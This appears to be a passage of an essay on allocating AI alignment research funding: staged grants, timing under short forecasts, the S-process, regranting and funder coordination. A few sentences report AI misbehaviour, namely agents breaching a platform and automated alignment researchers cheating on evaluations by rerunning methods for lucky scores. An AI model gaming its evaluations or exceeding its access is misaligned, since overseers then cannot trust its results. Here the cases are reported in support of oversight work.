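*Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) examines how the US Department of Energy should divide its budget among six technology areas. It is one of the most thorough exercises of this kind for public research.

One hundred experts estimated what 25 technologies would cost in 2030 at several levels of research funding, giving a low, middle and high figure for each. Chan and Diaz Anadon fed these estimates into MARKAL, a detailed model of the US energy system, and ran it 1,200 times. MARKAL accounts for interactions between technologies, such as better batteries making solar power more useful, or electric cars competing with efficient petrol cars. They then estimated the results for 262,144 combinations of research budgets and searched for the best way to split each of six total budgets.

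The table shows three of the six. Each cell gives the best yearly budget for an area, followed by the extra economic surplus in 2030 from one more dollar a year.

| Area | $2.5 billion in total | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy storage | $0.08bn, $190 | $0.66bn, $26 | $0.55bn, $2.80 |
| Solar panels | $0.10bn, $95 | $0.98bn, $26 | $1.06bn, $2.80 |
| Bioenergy | $0.15bn, $73 | $1.19bn, $26 | $1.59bn, $2.80 |
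| Vehicles | $0.33bn, $31 | $0.33bn, $20 | $2.87bn, $2.80 |
| Nuclear | $0.60bn, $15 | $0.60bn, $9.10 | $3.30bn, $2.80 |
| Fossil fuels | $1.25bn, $8.10 | $1.25bn, $5.10 | $3.13bn, $2.80 |

At $12.5 billion the marginal returns are equal, as they should be. Energy storage has by far the highest return at the smallest budget, but it receives the least money of the six because its returns fall so quickly. A funder who divided the $12.5 billion according to the original ranking would have almost exactly reversed the correct order of allocations.

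In the $2.5 billion column, half of the budget goes to fossil fuels, which have the lowest return. This happened because Chan and Diaz Anadon didn't extend their estimates beyond the range of budgets the experts had considered, and the experts had only considered large sums for fossil fuels. An alignment funder should therefore ask raters about small grants and about no grant at all, or it will have no basis for cutting an agenda.

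The precision of the figures is also misleading. For each area, Chan and Diaz Anadon used the estimates of one "representative" expert with typical views, so the results depend on six people's judgements. The research team itself supplied most of the correlations between technologies. The estimates date from 2009 to 2011, and the measure of benefit leaves out most environmental damage, including greenhouse gas emissions.

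Kurth, Keisler and colleagues (2017) later studied the department's carbon capture research in *A portfolio decision analysis approach to support energy research and development*. They found that optimizing the split of a budget change produced more value than spreading it equally or proportionally. They measured value with the same model that chose the split, so the optimized split was almost certain to score at least as well as the alternatives. Neither study compared its recommendations with how the research turned out.

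Morton and colleagues report a recurring complaint that research managers rarely use the advanced methods in this literature, although the evidence they cite is old. One remedy they mention is simpler methods that require less judgement from users.

Alignment has no equivalent of the energy model MARKAL, which could measure the benefits of cheaper batteries and cheaper reactors in the same unit. Raters have to estimate for themselves how much a result in theory or evaluations would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and no optimizer can improve those estimates. The calculation is easy for a small portfolio. If each of five agendas can receive $0, $5 million, $10 million or $20 million, there are only 1,024 possible splits. A spreadsheet can use a rater's estimates of the good each grant would do to find the best split within the budget. Repeating the search with each rater's estimates shows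 which grants are chosen even when raters disagree.

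## Funding in stages and choosing when to spend

A funder can pay for the first part of a project, look at the results and then decide whether to fund the rest. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to expand, continue or stop a project after learning more. A funder can also save some of its budget for later years, which raises similar questions about the budget as a whole.

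### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a project costs $22 million and has a 10% chance of producing a method that the funder values at $300 million. If the funder pays for everything at once, the project has an expected net value of 0.1 × 300 − 22, or $8 million.

Now suppose the first $2 million pays for a pilot. One pilot in five shows promise, and a promising project has a 50% chance of success if the funder then spends the remaining $20 million. The overall chance of success is still 10%, but the project is now worth much more:

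0.2 × (0.5 × 300 − 20) − 2 = $24 million

The extra $16 million comes entirely from stopping when the pilot shows no promise, which happens in 80% of cases and saves the funder $20 million each time. A funder who continues after half of the failed pilots gets only $16 million of value, and one who always continues gets $8 million.

Staging is worth less if the pilot delays the result. Let h be the probability that the delay makes the result useless, for instance because AI companies have already deployed the systems it was meant for. The method's expected value before costs is $30 million, so staging is worth (24 − 30h) million dollars. This is better than paying at once only if h is below about 53%.

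### Running pilots in parallel

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson argued that when early estimates are unreliable, it often makes sense to pay several teams to pursue competing designs through the cheap early stages and then back the best one.

Suppose four independent teams each propose a $22 million project like the one above, and the funder needs only one of them to work. Paying for all four in full gives a 34% chance of at least one success and is worth $15 million. If the funder instead pays for four pilots and continues with one promising project, it has a 59% chance of finding such a project, and the plan is worth 0.59 × 130 − 8, or $69 million.

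Running the pilots one at a time, and stopping at the first promising one, would save about $2 million on average but could take four times as long. A funder who thinks time is short should pay the extra $2 million to run them all at once. The gain shrinks if the teams share assumptions and would fail together, as some alignment methods probably would.

### Choosing what to try first

Sometimes a funder can't run everything in parallel, perhaps because the same few researchers would have to do all the work. In 1979, Martin Weitzman found the best order for trying prospects one at a time when the funder will use only the best result.

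Each prospect gets a reservation value, z. This is the result that the funder would need to have in hand already to be indifferent about paying for another try. If the prospect costs c and its uncertain result is X, then z solves:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The funder starts with the highest z and stops once it has a result at least as good as every remaining z. Here are two invented ways of detecting hidden goals in a model, each costing $20 million:

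| | Refine a known method | Try a new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | $50M or $90M, equally likely | 30% chance of $200M, otherwise nothing |
| Average result minus cost | $50M | $40M |
| Reservation value | $50M | $133M |

For the theory, solving 20 = 0.3 × (200 − z) gives a z of about 133. For the known method, solving 20 = 0.5 × (90 − z) gives a z of 50. The rule therefore puts the theory first, although its average is lower.

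Trying the theory first is worth $75 million overall, compared with $69 million for trying the known method first. If the theory succeeds, the funder can skip the known method and save $20 million. If the funder starts with the known method, the theory is still worth trying even after the method's best result, so the funder always pays for both. The theory's 70% chance of failure matters little because the funder can still try the known method afterwards.

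A deadline can reverse this. If there is time for only one project, the funder should choose the known method, which is worth $50 million on its own. In this example, the funder should start with the theory only if the chance of running out of time for a second project is below 37.5%. The rule also doesn't apply when results add up instead of replacing each other. For example, a better capability test and a better theory of multi-agent collusion are both useful, so the funder should judge each on its own merits.

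### Staged funding in practice

The best-studied public example is ARPA-E, an agency within the US Department of Energy that funds risky energy research. Its managers can end a project at their discretion if it fails to progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, and the agency expects more failures than the department's other applied programmes do.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff used their power to abandon projects or to shrink or expand their budgets and timelines. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut.

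This is decent evidence that attentive staff can recognize weak projects early, but weaker evidence that cutting them helped. ARPA-E didn't cut projects at random, and a team that has just lost part of its budget may publish less for that reason alone. Short-term outputs such as papers are also a poor guide to whether a project would have produced useful results ten years later. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can raise the productivity of public research when the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start.

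Alignment funders may gain more from expanding successful projects than ARPA-E's pattern suggests. Suppose that, in the first example, another $20 million after a promising pilot would raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%. The option to add that money would be worth 0.2 × (0.2 × 300 − 20), or $8 million, and a funder who used reviews only to find failures would miss it.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this way of funding suits research with a definite mission, on technologies at the start of an "S-curve", a pattern in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Several alignment agendas arguably fit. But the approach depends on programme directors who design programmes, choose projects and keep managing them, and the field is already short of grantmakers.

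The Laude Institute plans a newer scheme that works as a contest. Eight teams will each get $250,000 and six months to develop their projects and compete for a $10 million round. The money comes from the technology industry and the US National Science Foundation, which contributed $17.25 million. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the scheme to a startup accelerator and complains that the topics lean towards what industry wants.

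The seed grants cost only $2 million in total, so the organizers learn a good deal before committing $10 million. But eight teams working for six months each use up four years of one team's work, and if only one wins, most of that work is wasted unless the pilots are useful in themselves. Alignment funders could reduce the waste by judging each pilot against a fixed standard, so that two good teams can both continue.

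### What staging needs

A milestone is worth waiting for only if missing it would change the funder's decision. In the $22 million example, a promising pilot raised the chance of success to 50%. If it had raised the chance only to 15%, a project that failed the pilot would still have an 8.75% chance of success, worth $26 million before costs, so the funder should spend the remaining $20 million even after a bad result. In this example, stopping after a bad pilot makes sense only if a good one would raise the chance of success to more than 23%.

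Empirical work meets this condition fairly easily. A team training models to be less deceptive can find out within weeks whether its method reduces deception on a test it did not train for, and whether the method works on a larger model. A model may pass such tests for the wrong reasons, but a method that fails them probably doesn't work.

Theory is harder to fund in stages because a theorist might spend two years on definitions without producing a result, whether or not the approach is sound. Proofs can serve as milestones because other people can check them, but a correct proof about a simplified system leaves open whether the theorem applies to real models, which is often what the funder most needs to know. Finding obstacles may be a better early target. If a group tries to show that its approach can handle the simplest hard case and instead proves that it can't, the funder has a clear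 reason to stop.

The funder also has to be willing to act on a bad result. According to 80,000 Hours, several grantmakers thought they had told a grantee that the work was going poorly, but the grantee was shocked when the money ended. People can lose their jobs when a grant isn't renewed, so funders are tempted to give one more year. Failure is again harder to judge in theoretical work, because a funder can see the numbers from a failed experiment, but often only a theoretical programme's own researchers and their rivals can tell whether it is stuck.

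Funders can make stopping easier by writing down the stopping condition before the grant starts, and less painful by promising researchers six months' pay if the project ends. $2 million pays eight researchers $250,000 each for a year, so six months' pay would cost $1 million. The funder would owe this in four cases out of five, which lowers the staged project's value only from $24 million to $23.2 million.

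A guarantee like that also helps with recruitment. Researchers who can work at AI companies have little reason to accept a six-month contract, and good ones don't wait long. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving recalls a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major lab to start an organization. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Short contracts are probably least harmful for engineers, who can take their skills to another empirical project. Someone who gives up a career to spend years on one mathematical approach takes a bigger risk.

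Staging can also push researchers towards low-risk problems. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that funding and jobs in AI safety already favour unambitious work, and praises people who took risks that did not pay off. A commenter, Buck, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work. But Buck supported the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, so the objection was not to ambitious work in general.

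If renewal depends on visible results every six months, researchers will choose projects that produce them. But an ambitious agenda that nobody ever reviews can absorb talented people for years. A sensible compromise is for funders to review ambitious projects later and less often, but to be willing to end a project after a review.

### How Coefficient staged its largest theory grant

A large funder can move quickly. Coefficient confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

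The conditions concern growth, so they let Coefficient avoid paying for staff Resolution never hires and computers it doesn't need. But as Resolution describes them, they don't depend on whether the research succeeds. Resolution could hire well, make little progress on alignment and still qualify for the second part.

Coefficient also committed a larger share of the money, 68%, than the funder in the earlier example, who committed 9% before learning anything. It had some good reasons. Resolution wants to pay well above nonprofit rates and hire people whom AI companies also want, and a small first grant might have made that impossible. A funder can't run a cheap pilot of a project that has a minimum workable size, and Resolution's plan depends on a critical mass of researchers working together, so a tenth of the money might have bought much less than a tenth of the progress.

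Resolution thinks theory has become easier to test. It argues that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing", and that current AI systems can make nontrivial theoretical progress. If Resolution is right, Coefficient might learn within a year whether AI-assisted theory works. That information may mostly benefit other funders. Resolution plans to seek larger sums from a mix of donors once it can demonstrate success, so those donors can wait for the results that Coefficient paid for.

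A funder who wanted more of that benefit could have tied part of the conditional money to research results. For example, it could have paid that part only if outside theorists agreed, after a year, that Resolution had solved a problem named in advance or shown why it can't be solved.

### How much delay a short forecast allows

Whether to stage funding at all depends on h, and some forecasters now expect very capable AI soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on November 10. The forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

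The table applies that range to the $22 million project. It assumes that the result is useless once such AI exists and that the risk is the same every month. The value of paying at once stays at $8 million because the original 10% chance of success already allows for the time the full project takes.

| Delay caused by the pilot | 35% chance within a year | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $20.9M | $19.2M | $17.1M |
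| 6 months | $18.2M | $15.2M | $11.7M |
| 12 months | $13.5M | $9.0M | $4.5M |

A six-month pilot beats paying at once across the whole range. A one-year pilot does so only if the chance is below 53%. So short forecasts are a good reason to shorten pilots, but they don't justify skipping one for a project this uncertain. They also make gaps between stages expensive. At a 50% annual chance, leaving a team idle for six weeks while the funder decides would cost about $2.3 million, so the funder should review the pilot before it ends.

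These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Three months later the forecasts moved sharply, mainly because METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

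Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that by November. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and the group's different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. A funder should take a short deadline seriously, but a plan that makes sense only if AI arrives in 2027 relies on an estimate that has changed a lot within a year.

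The table's most pessimistic assumption, that results lose all their value, may be true of a method for training today's models. It is probably false of a method for checking the work of AI systems that do research, because companies would need that method most when those systems arrive. The case for rushing is strongest for work that has to be ready by then, such as oversight tools and tests of whether models sabotage research. A funder who gives substantial weight to 2030 or later has more reason to support slow theoretical work than one who expects these systems in 2027, unless AI can speed that work up.

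Some people who expect superintelligence reach a different conclusion. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems, arguing that current alignment theory is nowhere near sufficient. If only such work can prevent disaster, a small chance of finishing it in time may be worth more than finishing something inadequate. This disagreement is about how hard alignment is, so forecasting when superintelligence will arrive cannot resolve it.

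### Giving before the new money arrives

A second argument for spending soon holds regardless of when powerful AI arrives. If the field is about to receive much more money, a dollar will do more good now than later, because the marginal value of funding falls as the total grows. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Even a small part of that, spent on alignment, would change which agendas are neglected.

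*We need unhobbled donors* argues that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, so individual donors and small funders should give most of their own money first and seed neglected projects that the largest funders won't. Jeff Kaufman makes a related case in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*. Kaufman's household had given away half since 2014. In 2025 it drew on savings to give 81%, partly because money spent now can set up organizations that will spend the later money well.

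Organizations take time to build, so they can help in an emergency only if they already exist. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. A funder who started looking for investigators after the breach would have been too late.

This argument supports funding small agendas that could grow, particularly multi-agent safety, and anything that trains future supervisors. It is weaker for an agenda that already has several large groups. The extra money could fail to appear, or go mostly to other causes. A funder that gave early would then have left its grantees with bigger payrolls and no second donor, so it should keep enough in reserve to help them shrink in an orderly way.

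### What cheaper research labour changes

The best reason to hold money back is that AI may soon do some of the research much more cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers. They tested these on ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document.

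For each failure, five automated researchers spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small open model and sharing their results. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the researchers had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures that the humans worked on, the automated researchers found something better than the human ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting them from a human idea made no difference to their results.

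Chen and colleagues estimate that each automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Running five for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computing power for training, while the same 240 hours of human work would cost $36,000.

The comparison favors the automated researchers in some ways. People could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated researchers' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. But a funder deciding what to buy needn't care whether the comparison was fair, because for $960 it can get 150 attempts at a measurable problem, and people can improve on the best one.

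Whether a funder should wait depends on how far the price of the work will fall. If the same work will cost a fifth as much next year, waiting buys five times as much of it, so the funder should spend now only if a year's delay would destroy more than 80% of its value. If the price will fall by only a fifth, that threshold drops to 20%. Suppose two projects, one with each price drop, face the same deadline, and waiting a year carries a 35% to 65% chance of missing it. The funder should then wait to buy the project with the larger price drop and buy the other immediately.

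Progress in AI tends to make research labour cheaper and bring deadlines closer at the same time. If AI research labour becomes cheap in 2027, funders may have only months to use it. A funder holding a reserve to buy that labour needs to have staff, grantees and access to computing power ready in advance.

Chen and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to research that people struggle to judge, such as scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows. An automated researcher needs a score to improve, so it cannot work on a failure that nobody has found or measured. A failure that appears only after an AI agent has worked for days also takes far longer to test than one that appears in a half-hour training run. The team worries that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning an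 unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and the team warns that a more determined system might manipulate the evaluation itself.

Tuning a training method against an existing benchmark is becoming cheap, and AI companies have strong reasons to do it themselves. The same team has already used one Claude model to train an early version of a stronger one. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Charitable funders would probably do more good by paying for what automated researchers lack, such as realistic tests for failures that have no benchmark and ways to catch automated researchers that cheat. Models are also still poor at judging research proposals, so people have to decide which problems the automated researchers should work on.

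### Keeping a reserve

If AI labour becomes very productive, a donor with money left could buy a lot of it. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss this case in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode on giving during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. A reserve is also valuable if researchers learn in 2027 which agendas work, because the donor can then use those findings to decide what to fund, as with the results of a pilot.

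A crash in AI shares is another possible reason to hold cash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the value or revenue of the leading AI companies is to fall by around 80% within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that many safety funders are heavily exposed to such a fall, including those whose money didn't come from the AI companies.

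If a crash also cut the field's funding by 80%, each remaining dollar would do five times as much good, assuming logarithmic returns. Another commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less in that world, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. If the problem became half as pressing, each dollar would do only two and a half times as much good. With a 10% chance of a crash, a dollar held in cash would then do, on average, 1.15 times as much good as a dollar spent today (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5). A dollar left in AI shares would do only 0.95 times as much, because it would lose 80% of its value in the crash.

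The risk of a crash is a clearer reason to sell AI shares than to delay grants. A 15% gain is too small to justify waiting two years if there is a substantial chance that powerful AI arrives first. It can justify keeping a modest reserve, especially for theory and other long projects. These would have more time to produce results if AI progress were slower, and would be badly hurt if their only funder ran out of money.

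The arguments on timing split each agenda internally, and a funder can use them to decide which parts to buy first.

| Agenda | Spend soon on | Hold money for |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities and failures that nobody can yet measure | Running established tests on each new model |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check the work of automated researchers | Tuning methods that already have a reliable score |
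| Interpretability | Tools that could reveal a cheating or deceptive researcher | Routine analysis of many models |
| Alignment theory | Stating what a useful proof would have to show, and keeping teams together | AI time to search for the proofs |
| Multi-agent safety | Founding teams and building testbeds | Large experiments with many agents |

A reserve needs a spending rule, because money without a plan tends to go unspent for another year. The rule could name an event that triggers spending, such as automated researchers making progress on a problem that has no benchmark, and a date after which the funder spends the money regardless. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, each month of delay reduces the expected value of work that must be finished before it arrives by about 6%.

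## Sharing the decision among several judges and checking it afterwards

A funder that collects ratings from several judges usually averages them, which hides disagreement. If half the judges rate an agenda 5 out of 5 and the other half rate it 1, it ties with an agenda that everyone rates 3. But suppose a 5 means funding the agenda would do 100 units of good, a 3 means 10 units and a 1 means almost none. If the two halves of the panel are equally likely to be right, the expected good from funding the disputed agenda is about 50 units, compared with 10 for the other.

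On a different scale, the two agendas could be equally good on average. The disputed one would still have an advantage if a cheap pilot could show who is right before the funder spends most of the money. But if the sceptics know of a fatal flaw that the enthusiasts have missed, the disputed agenda is worth very little. A funder needs to find out why the judges disagree, and also needs a method that lets a few enthusiasts fund what they believe in.

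### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund designed it to favour projects that at least one judge is excited about, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. It has five steps:

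1. Each judge, or "recommender", draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do as the applicant's total grows.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates the grants. The recommenders take turns, each giving to the applicant where more money would do the most good by that recommender's own curves.
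5. Tallinn sees the result and can make final adjustments.

In this invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $300,000. The table shows how much good they think each successive $100,000 would do.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, theory group | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana, evaluations group | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
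| Ben, evaluations group | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Ana gives her first $100,000 to theory and Ben gives his to evaluations. If Ana were alone, she would give her next $100,000 to evaluations, which she values at 11. But Ben has already given that amount, and she values another $100,000 for evaluations at only 6, so she gives to theory again. By the end, each group has $300,000.

If the funder averaged the two recommenders' curves instead, evaluations would get $500,000 and theory $100,000. Ben would have more influence simply because he uses bigger numbers. In the S-process, the software compares Ben's numbers only with each other, so doubling them all would change nothing.

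The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses averaging alongside its human judges. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that makes recommendations from the average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. In 2025 it recommended $3.58 million, 42% of it for three organizations. The largest sum, $676,000, was for FAR.AI, although none of the fund's three groups of recommenders had recommended more than $170,000 for it.

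The synthetic recommender gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $1.56 million from one group of recommenders, $46,000 from another and nothing from the third. An averaging panel might still have funded the institute, because the other judges had less reason to add money once one group had paid. But 30 of the 88 grants listed came entirely from one group, and many of those would have been at risk if every grant had needed broad support.

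A funder that relies on the most enthusiastic judge will tend to overrate projects. If twelve judges make independent errors of the same typical size, the most favourable of their estimates will be too high by 1.6 standard errors on average. This can waste money on useless projects. More seriously, one judge can fund a harmful project even when the other eleven see the danger, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. A funder can let one enthusiast approve ordinary grants but require wider agreement when any judge expects a project to do harm.

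### The latest rounds and their problems

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, after estimating $10 million to $20 million. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that every round from the second half of 2022 to 2024 also exceeded its estimate. For 2026, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds. The Freedom Track alone reached $31.22 million, according to Manifund.

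The recommenders' curves show how priorities change as the budget grows, which a single score for each organization could not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used them in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) to simulate distributing an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, as a guide for other donors. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would get $780,000 of the first sum and $950,000 of the second. METR would get $220,000 and $1.21 million. The recommenders thought SecureBio's most urgent needs should be funded first, but that METR could use much more money after that.

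The process is under strain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times and still thinks well of the process overall. In 2026, each recommender was expected to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications that had passed an initial filter, or about nine minutes per application. They only had to skim most of them, but Mowshowitz complains that the procedure took up much of their time by making everyone return to every application several times. He has consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time.

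He also found it hard to put so many conflicting considerations into one curve, and saw no way to fix this without making the process more complicated. The number of applications would be less of a problem for a funder comparing five agendas, since five judges could each draw five curves in a day. The curves would show how much funding each judge thinks each agenda could absorb.

### Giving individuals their own budgets

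Regranting goes further than the S-process by giving someone a budget and letting them make grants without a committee's approval. The FTX Future Fund used this method in 2022, before its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Manifund also uses it. A regrantor can act within days and may know promising people who would never write an application.

The published evidence on how well this worked is mostly anecdotal. *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) relays secondhand claims that some groups of friends began performing for regrantors, and that one regrantor chose grantees they found attractive. FTX kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting relationships. Austin Chen of Manifund, which publishes its regrantors' names, respects that reasoning but suspects that secrecy didn't work well. Chen also thinks the larger mistakes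 were good grants that nobody made, which are harder to notice than bad ones.

Funders can check regrantors' grants by having other judges review them later. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that lets several funders use a version of the S-process together, will do this automatically. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round goes back into the regrantor's budget (Oliver Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Regrantors whose choices impress the evaluators can therefore keep giving, while the others run out of money. But this also gives regrantors a reason to fund what the evaluators already like.

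The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar system of early "speculation grants". In 2025, $6.15 million of these were within the amounts that recommenders later endorsed, and another $0.59 million, at seven organizations, exceeded them. These figures don't measure how often the early grantors were wrong, because the $0.59 million leaves out any early grant to a project that the recommenders rejected completely.

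### Dividing the budget by worldview

More evidence will not quickly settle some deep disagreements. Someone who expects current training methods to fail completely will rate almost every agenda differently from someone who expects those methods to work with modest improvements. A funder that finds both views plausible can set aside a budget for each and let people who hold that view spend it. Holden Karnofsky argued for this approach in 2016, and Open Philanthropy used it to divide money among causes such as global health, animal welfare and the long-term future.

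A funder with $50 million might give $20 million to judges who think alignment is very hard, $20 million to judges who expect it to be manageable and $10 million to judges who worry most about interactions between many systems. Each group can then award grants from its share without persuading the others. The division also protects an agenda such as theory from losing all its money when one sceptical person joins the staff.

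The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks resemble worldview budgets. In 2025, six recommenders served on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track and three on the Freedom Track. However, the labels had little control over the money:

| Track | Expected | Recommended by the track's members |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6M to $12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom | $2M to $4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness | $2M to $4M | $1.8M |

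Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, although members of the Freedom Track recommended almost $14 million. The fund says recommenders often crossed the boundaries between tracks. So choosing the judges mattered much more than naming the themes. A funder that wants a fixed budget for theory therefore has to restrict what its judges can spend it on.

A strict division can also waste money. If the "very hard" group finds only $12 million of good projects, it shouldn't spend the other $8 million on poor ones just to protect its share. It should be able to save the money, or lend it to another group and get it back in a later year.

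### Drawing lots among good proposals

Reviewers are often little better than chance at ranking a shortlist of good proposals, so some public science funders reject the weak proposals and draw lots among the rest.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research, since 2013. In a survey of applicants that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported it for other types of grant. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to choose between applications near the funding line that its reviewers can't separate. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial of drawing lots among all the small-grant applications that met its quality standard. It later reported more awards to researchers from minority ethnic backgrounds and to a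 wider range of universities, and extended the trial.

These experiences suggest that applicants will accept a lottery for some grants and that it can change who receives money. They don't show whether the funders got better research.

How much good a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how much the projects differ in value. Suppose a funder can pay for half of a shortlist, and reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2 with the projects' true value, which has a standard deviation of 30% of the average. Choosing the top half by score would produce only about 5% more good than drawing lots, so a lottery would be worthwhile if it saved much staff time. If the standard deviation were 200% of the average, choosing by score would produce about 32% more. Many people think alignment research is like the second case, with a few projects doing most of the good.

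A lottery is therefore most suitable for small grants, such as $50,000 for a researcher to spend three months testing an idea. It makes little sense for choosing among five whole agendas, because the funder can examine each one closely and fund all of them.

### When several funders act at once

Investors want to be early because early investors get a larger share of a successful company, but in charity everyone wants to be last, as Lightcone Commons points out on its website. If two funders like the same project, whichever one waits may keep its money for something only it would support. If both wait, the project may fail or its founder may take another job.

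Lightcone Commons deals with this by splitting shared costs in proportion to how much each funder is giving away in the round. In Habryka's example, one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000. With equal budgets, they pay $50,000 and $100,000. If the second has three times the first's budget, they pay $25,000 and $125,000.

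A funder could still pretend not to care about a popular project and let others fund it. Mowshowitz thinks this would be obvious to everyone else, which is plausible as long as the group is small and its members know each other. Whenever one funder changes plans, the others can change theirs, and the round ends only when everyone approves.

A donor can also make its gift conditional on other donors giving. Tallinn offered $10 million for the platform's first round if other funders provided another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 28% of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which it pays only if outside donors give too. Such pledges reduce free-riding, but the grantee has to spend time raising money and doesn't get the pledged money if nobody matches it.

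Copying also makes funders more likely to miss good but unusual projects. Suppose each of five funders has a 30% chance of recognizing such a project. The chance that at least one funds it is 83% if they judge independently, but only 30% if four of them copy the largest. Sharing evaluations saves time, but funders should write down their own first impressions before they read anyone else's.

Funders also need to decide how to judge a project that others have rejected. 80,000 Hours warns that some of these projects were rejected for good reasons. Suppose 20% of proposals are good, and a typical funder rejects 40% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. After one rejection, the chance that a proposal is good falls to 10%. After a second independent rejection, it falls to about 5%. But if the second funder only copied the first, the chance is still 10%, and if neither had time to read the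 proposal, it is still 20%.

A funder can learn little from the number of times other funders have rejected a project until it knows how they decided. It can find out in a short call whether they found a flaw, thought the project was outside their remit, or never looked at it. This matters particularly for theory and other agendas that few grantmakers feel able to assess, where a project may be rejected many times by people who didn't read past the first page.

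### Depending on one large funder

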